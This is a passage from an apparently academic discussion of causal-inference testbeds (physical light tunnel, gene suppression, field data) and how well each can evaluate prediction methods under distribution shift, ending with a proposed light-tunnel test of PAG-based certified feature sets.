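| Physical testbed | The graph and what changed | Whether the tests and searches work on real measurements, and which edges they get wrong | Whether such shifts happen in practice |
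| Gene suppression | What changed, but not the graph | Whether a method copes with many hidden causes | Why it fails, if it does |
| Field data | Often neither | Whether a method beats ordinary training under shifts that really occur | Why it fails, and what a larger shift would do |

The choice of target also limits what a comparison can show. Kostin and colleagues chose strong shifts, which are suited to testing protection but don't show how often it will be needed. Nastl and Hardt used the splits that came with their datasets, which better reflect ordinary conditions but may leave out the rare change that does the most harm.

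We could use the light tunnel to test methods that work from a partial graph in a way that none of these three studies did. We would learn a PAG from some of the tunnel's environments, with several variables hidden, declare which mechanisms will change next, and certify a feature set. We could then check the certificate against the known graph and use a new intervention to measure how much error it had prevented. If the certified predictor failed, we could trace the failure to a particular missing edge or reversed arrow, which is impossible with hospital records. We could also repeat the test with fewer source environments to find out when the method stops certifying anything, and whether it starts to make mistakes before then.
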